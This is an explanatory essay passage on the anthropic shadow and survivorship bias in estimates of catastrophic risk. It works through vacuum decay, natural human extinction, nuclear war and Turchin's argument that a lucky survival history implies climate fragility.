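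Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Their arguments are informal, and they leave the full theory to later work. A class that contains only people in year two seems too small by their standard, because it leaves out the observers in year one, who must be counted to work out how many worlds failed to last.

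Finnveden found no mention of reference classes in the paper by Ćirković and colleagues, and he thinks this particular one would be strange to assume without argument. Alexander concluded that the shadow might still exist, but only under assumptions about as odd as those behind other anthropic paradoxes. Trammell expects that any rule that produces the shadow would have stranger consequences than either SSA or SIA.

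## What does the dispute change in actual risk estimates?

Correcting for the anthropic shadow has changed published estimates by far less than a factor of 5.5. For vacuum decay, a speculative disaster in physics, the correction nearly halves the shortest average interval between disasters that the evidence allows. For natural extinction, it raises the upper limit on the yearly risk by about a fifth, unless one makes an extreme assumption about how humans became scientists. For nuclear war, the shortness of the record matters more than survivorship bias.

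### Vacuum decay

Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form and spread at close to the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. In *How stable is our vacuum?* (1983), Hut and Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could trigger such a bubble.

They looked for the answer in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that sometimes collide with each other. By their count, about 100,000 collisions at energies of 10¹¹ GeV or more had taken place in our past light cone, the region from which a bubble could have reached us by now. An energy of 10¹¹ GeV is roughly seven million times that of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. No bubble had arrived, so they called the danger from accelerators "completely negligible".

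According to this reasoning, an accelerator disaster should be much rarer than a natural one, because nature produces far more of these collisions, and natural disasters must be rare because we are still here. Ćirković and colleagues accept the comparison with nature but reject the inference from our survival. Nobody survives vacuum decay, so Q is zero, and they write that the argument "should provide us no comfort". They find the same error in a 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider.

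They prefer the method of *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, in which Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation as evidence instead of its survival. If vacuum decay strikes a region of space once in τ years on average, the chance that the region is still intact t years after the Big Bang is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, planets that form late seldom last long enough to have observers, so most observers live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with a model of when habitable planets form and found that if τ were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 percent of observers would live on a planet as young as ours or younger. The result doesn't depend on how long life takes to evolve, which is unknown.

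Thomas objects that this takes the existence of observers for granted and uses only what the formation date adds. He puts the survival evidence back in, which is 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay. (He calls this Earth's age, but it is the time since the Big Bang.) The limit at 95 percent confidence then rises to about 4.5 billion years. The same formula gives the other two figures in the last column:

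| Confidence | Shortest τ from Earth's formation date | Shortest τ from all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

The physical assumptions matter more than this difference. Kent (2005) points out in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the formation date is informative only if the hazard can also act before a planet exists. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, and a late planet is as likely as an early one to last any given number of years. The objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would stop planets from forming at all. For black holes and strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into their own kind), Tegmark and Bostrom had evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. The solar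 system's other planets are intact after 4.6 billion years, and astronomers see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

Kent also disputes the figure for accelerators. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that natural disasters of this kind are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those an accelerator would cause, so one natural disaster in a billion years would imply an accelerator risk of 10⁻¹² a year. According to Kent, the safety report they relied on supports only a factor of ten under its most cautious assumptions. The risk could then be 100 times higher, as high as 10⁻¹⁰ a year, whereas the dispute over the shadow changes τ by less than a factor of two.

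In an earlier paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), Kent identified a limit on survival evidence that applies regardless of who is observing. If the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) were almost certain to produce a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 of them on the Moon, so the Moon's survival rules out near-certainty. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon could be as low as one, in which case the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving.

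*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that RHIC had run for five years on a flawed safety report before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the selection effect and repaired the argument. If Thomas is right, that repair was unnecessary. Physicists can also avoid the question by working from theory. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) calculates that starting vacuum decay would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons, and that a high-energy collision is about as unlikely to produce them as the vacuum is to decay by itself. That conclusion depends on the Standard Model of particle physics and uses no evidence about how long Earth has lasted.

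### Natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to limit the risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, μt is about 14 and the chance of surviving this long is less than one in a million, so they conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. Ruling out every rate that gives less than a 10% chance of survival lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying the same threshold to the 2 million years of the genus *Homo* lowers it to 1 in 870,000.

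They then test whether observer selection could undermine this result. Nobody could estimate humanity's extinction rate until humans had developed abilities such as language, writing and science, a stage the paper calls "observerhood". The correction takes it as given that humanity survives long enough to reach that stage. Its size depends on whether the stage could have come early. These are the limits at the one-in-a-million standard, with the third calculated from the paper's formula:

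| How humans reached observerhood | Highest yearly risk not ruled out |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 14,000 |
| By a single chance step, however improbable | 1 in 12,000 |
| After exactly 190,000 years | 1 in 720 |
| After exactly 200,000 years | No limit |

A chance step makes little difference because a species in a very dangerous world has little time to take it. Suppose the step takes a million years on average but extinction usually comes after 1,000. The few species that become observers will typically have done so within about 1,000 years, so they won't find a 200,000-year record behind them. With a fixed waiting time, no species can become observers early, so every observer finds a long record however dangerous the world is.

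Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the fixed time implausible. If the extinction risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). If we accept luck on that scale, we should also accept that science could have started early by luck. Archaeological evidence also supports the possibility of an earlier start. Modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago.

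Thomas rejects the correction even if the waiting time was fixed. Suppose it was 190,000 years and the risk was at the uncorrected limit of 6.9 in 100,000 a year. The chance of surviving the last 10,000 years would then be about one half, and the corrected method uses only this figure. But the chance of surviving the first 190,000 years would be about 2 in a million, and multiplying the two gives the original one in a million. We know from archaeology that our ancestors survived those years, so Thomas sees no reason to leave them out. His limit stays at 1 in 14,000 a year whichever model of observerhood is right.

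Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and even a high estimate of the typical mammal's extinction rate is 1.8 per million years, well below the limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also look for signs that the Toba eruption nearly wiped out humans. If it had, other great apes should have suffered too, but most show no collapse in numbers at that time. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. This makes the 10 percent survival chance in "Anthropic Shadow" look much too low for Toba.

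### Nuclear war

The upper limit on natural extinction risk applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it doesn't cover nuclear weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, his estimate implies an extinction risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their upper limit for the natural rate.

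In 2023, the researcher Jessica Taylor tested some people's argument that, because of the anthropic shadow, surviving the Cold War shows nothing about how dangerous it was. She compared two equally likely hypotheses, one giving humanity a 1 percent chance of survival and the other a 90 percent chance. By Bayes's rule, survival lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 50 percent to 1.1 percent (0.01/0.91), whereas a full anthropic shadow would leave it at 50 percent. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) both give the 1.1 percent figure, because all the surviving worlds in her example have the same population.

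The anthropic shadow should be weak for nuclear war in any case, because such a war would probably leave survivors. If nuclear wars were frequent and people rebuilt after them, we should expect to find traces of a past one.

Taylor's example rules out an extreme danger, but an 81-year record is too short to rule out a serious one. When an event has not happened in n years, the upper limit on its yearly chance at 95 percent confidence is about 3/n. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so the limit is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year. If the true risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would be 44 percent. At 0.1 percent a year it would be 92 percent, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk.

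The same limit would apply to a power station that had run for 81 years without a fire, so it does not depend on observer selection. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, although only one country had nuclear weapons until 1949 and nine have them now. For natural extinction, the rule gives a limit of 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 a year. The nuclear limit is about 2,500 times higher only because the nuclear record is that much shorter.

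### Where a clean record misleads

Ćirković was right that Earth's past is a poor guide to other planets. Suppose that, of 1,000 planets, half have a 90 percent chance of staying inhabited and half have a 1 percent chance. About 455 will still be inhabited, and 450 of those are the safer kind, so someone living on one can be 99 percent confident that their own planet is safer. But half of the original 1,000 were dangerous, as were 495 of the 545 that are now empty, so settlers looking for an empty planet should not expect it to be as safe as their own.

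Survivorship bias can also come from how an analyst builds a data set. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) finds an example on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Suppose forecasters correctly expect 100 events to be spread evenly over ten years. After two years, about 20 will have happened, all of them early. An analyst who checks only those 20 will conclude that events come sooner than people forecast, because the other 80 are missing from the data. This bias is easy to remove, since the analyst can find and include the missing questions.

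An accurate record can also mislead if the causes of the danger have changed. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) lists nuclear bombs among the threats that technology has created in the last century and predicts that further advances will make worse weapons possible. Older evidence can still help where people have only modified a natural danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a natural disease could pose an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as their limit allows. Anyone who believes the risk is that high has to explain the increase, for example by the speed of modern travel.

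### A fragile climate?

Alexey Turchin thinks the anthropic shadow is real and that the main danger it implies is fragility. His paper *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) imagines a catastrophe that sterilises half of all Earth-like planets every 100 million years. Earth would have had a 1 in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years, yet its remaining life expectancy would still be on the order of 100 million years. But if the danger builds up like the pressure in a balloon, the catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off.

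Turchin applies this to global warming. Some simulations suggest that a planet like Earth can settle into a much hotter state, with an average temperature of about 57°C. Turchin uses past climates to place the tipping point somewhere between 15°C and 45°C of warming. He divides these figures by ten to allow for the anthropic shadow, which gives 1.5°C to 4.5°C. About 55 million years ago Earth warmed by at least 8°C and later cooled again, but he doesn't find this reassuring, because nobody would be here if the warming had become runaway.

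Thomas's argument applies to this reasoning too. Earth's survival favours a half-life of a billion years over one of 100 million by more than a trillion to one. Turchin concedes that SIA rules out the most extreme shadows, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but replies that safe planets may be very rare. If 10,000 planets each have a 1 percent chance of surviving and only ten are completely safe, then 100 of the 110 survivors come from the dangerous group. The arithmetic is right, but survival has cut the odds of danger from 1,000 to 1 down to 10 to 1. The conclusion depends on the assumed starting numbers, and Turchin admits there are no data on them. His best support is a 2020 study by Toby Tyrrell, whose simulations of many planets suggest that Earth stayed habitable partly by luck.

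Past luck doesn't necessarily make something fragile. In the online discussion of *A Pin and a Balloon*, one reader compared a plane full of bullet holes, which may break up on landing, with a tank that every shell happened to miss, which is as strong as any other tank. Turchin agreed that fragility depends on the mechanism, and he doesn't claim fragility for gamma-ray bursts. For the climate, he assumes that the safe amount of warming shrinks in proportion to Earth's life expectancy. He gives no physical reason for this, so the range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C has little support.

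The studies he cites estimate that a runaway or near-runaway greenhouse would require between 3,360 and 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 1,000 by 2100 in a worst-case scenario. He accepts that climate models are the best guide available, but notes that scientists check them against past climates. His stronger point is that people are releasing carbon dioxide unusually fast, while the seabed and frozen ground may hold more methane than they did 55 million years ago. Faster warming could release that methane faster than the atmosphere can break it down. This is a reason to doubt that past warm periods show what will happen now, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.
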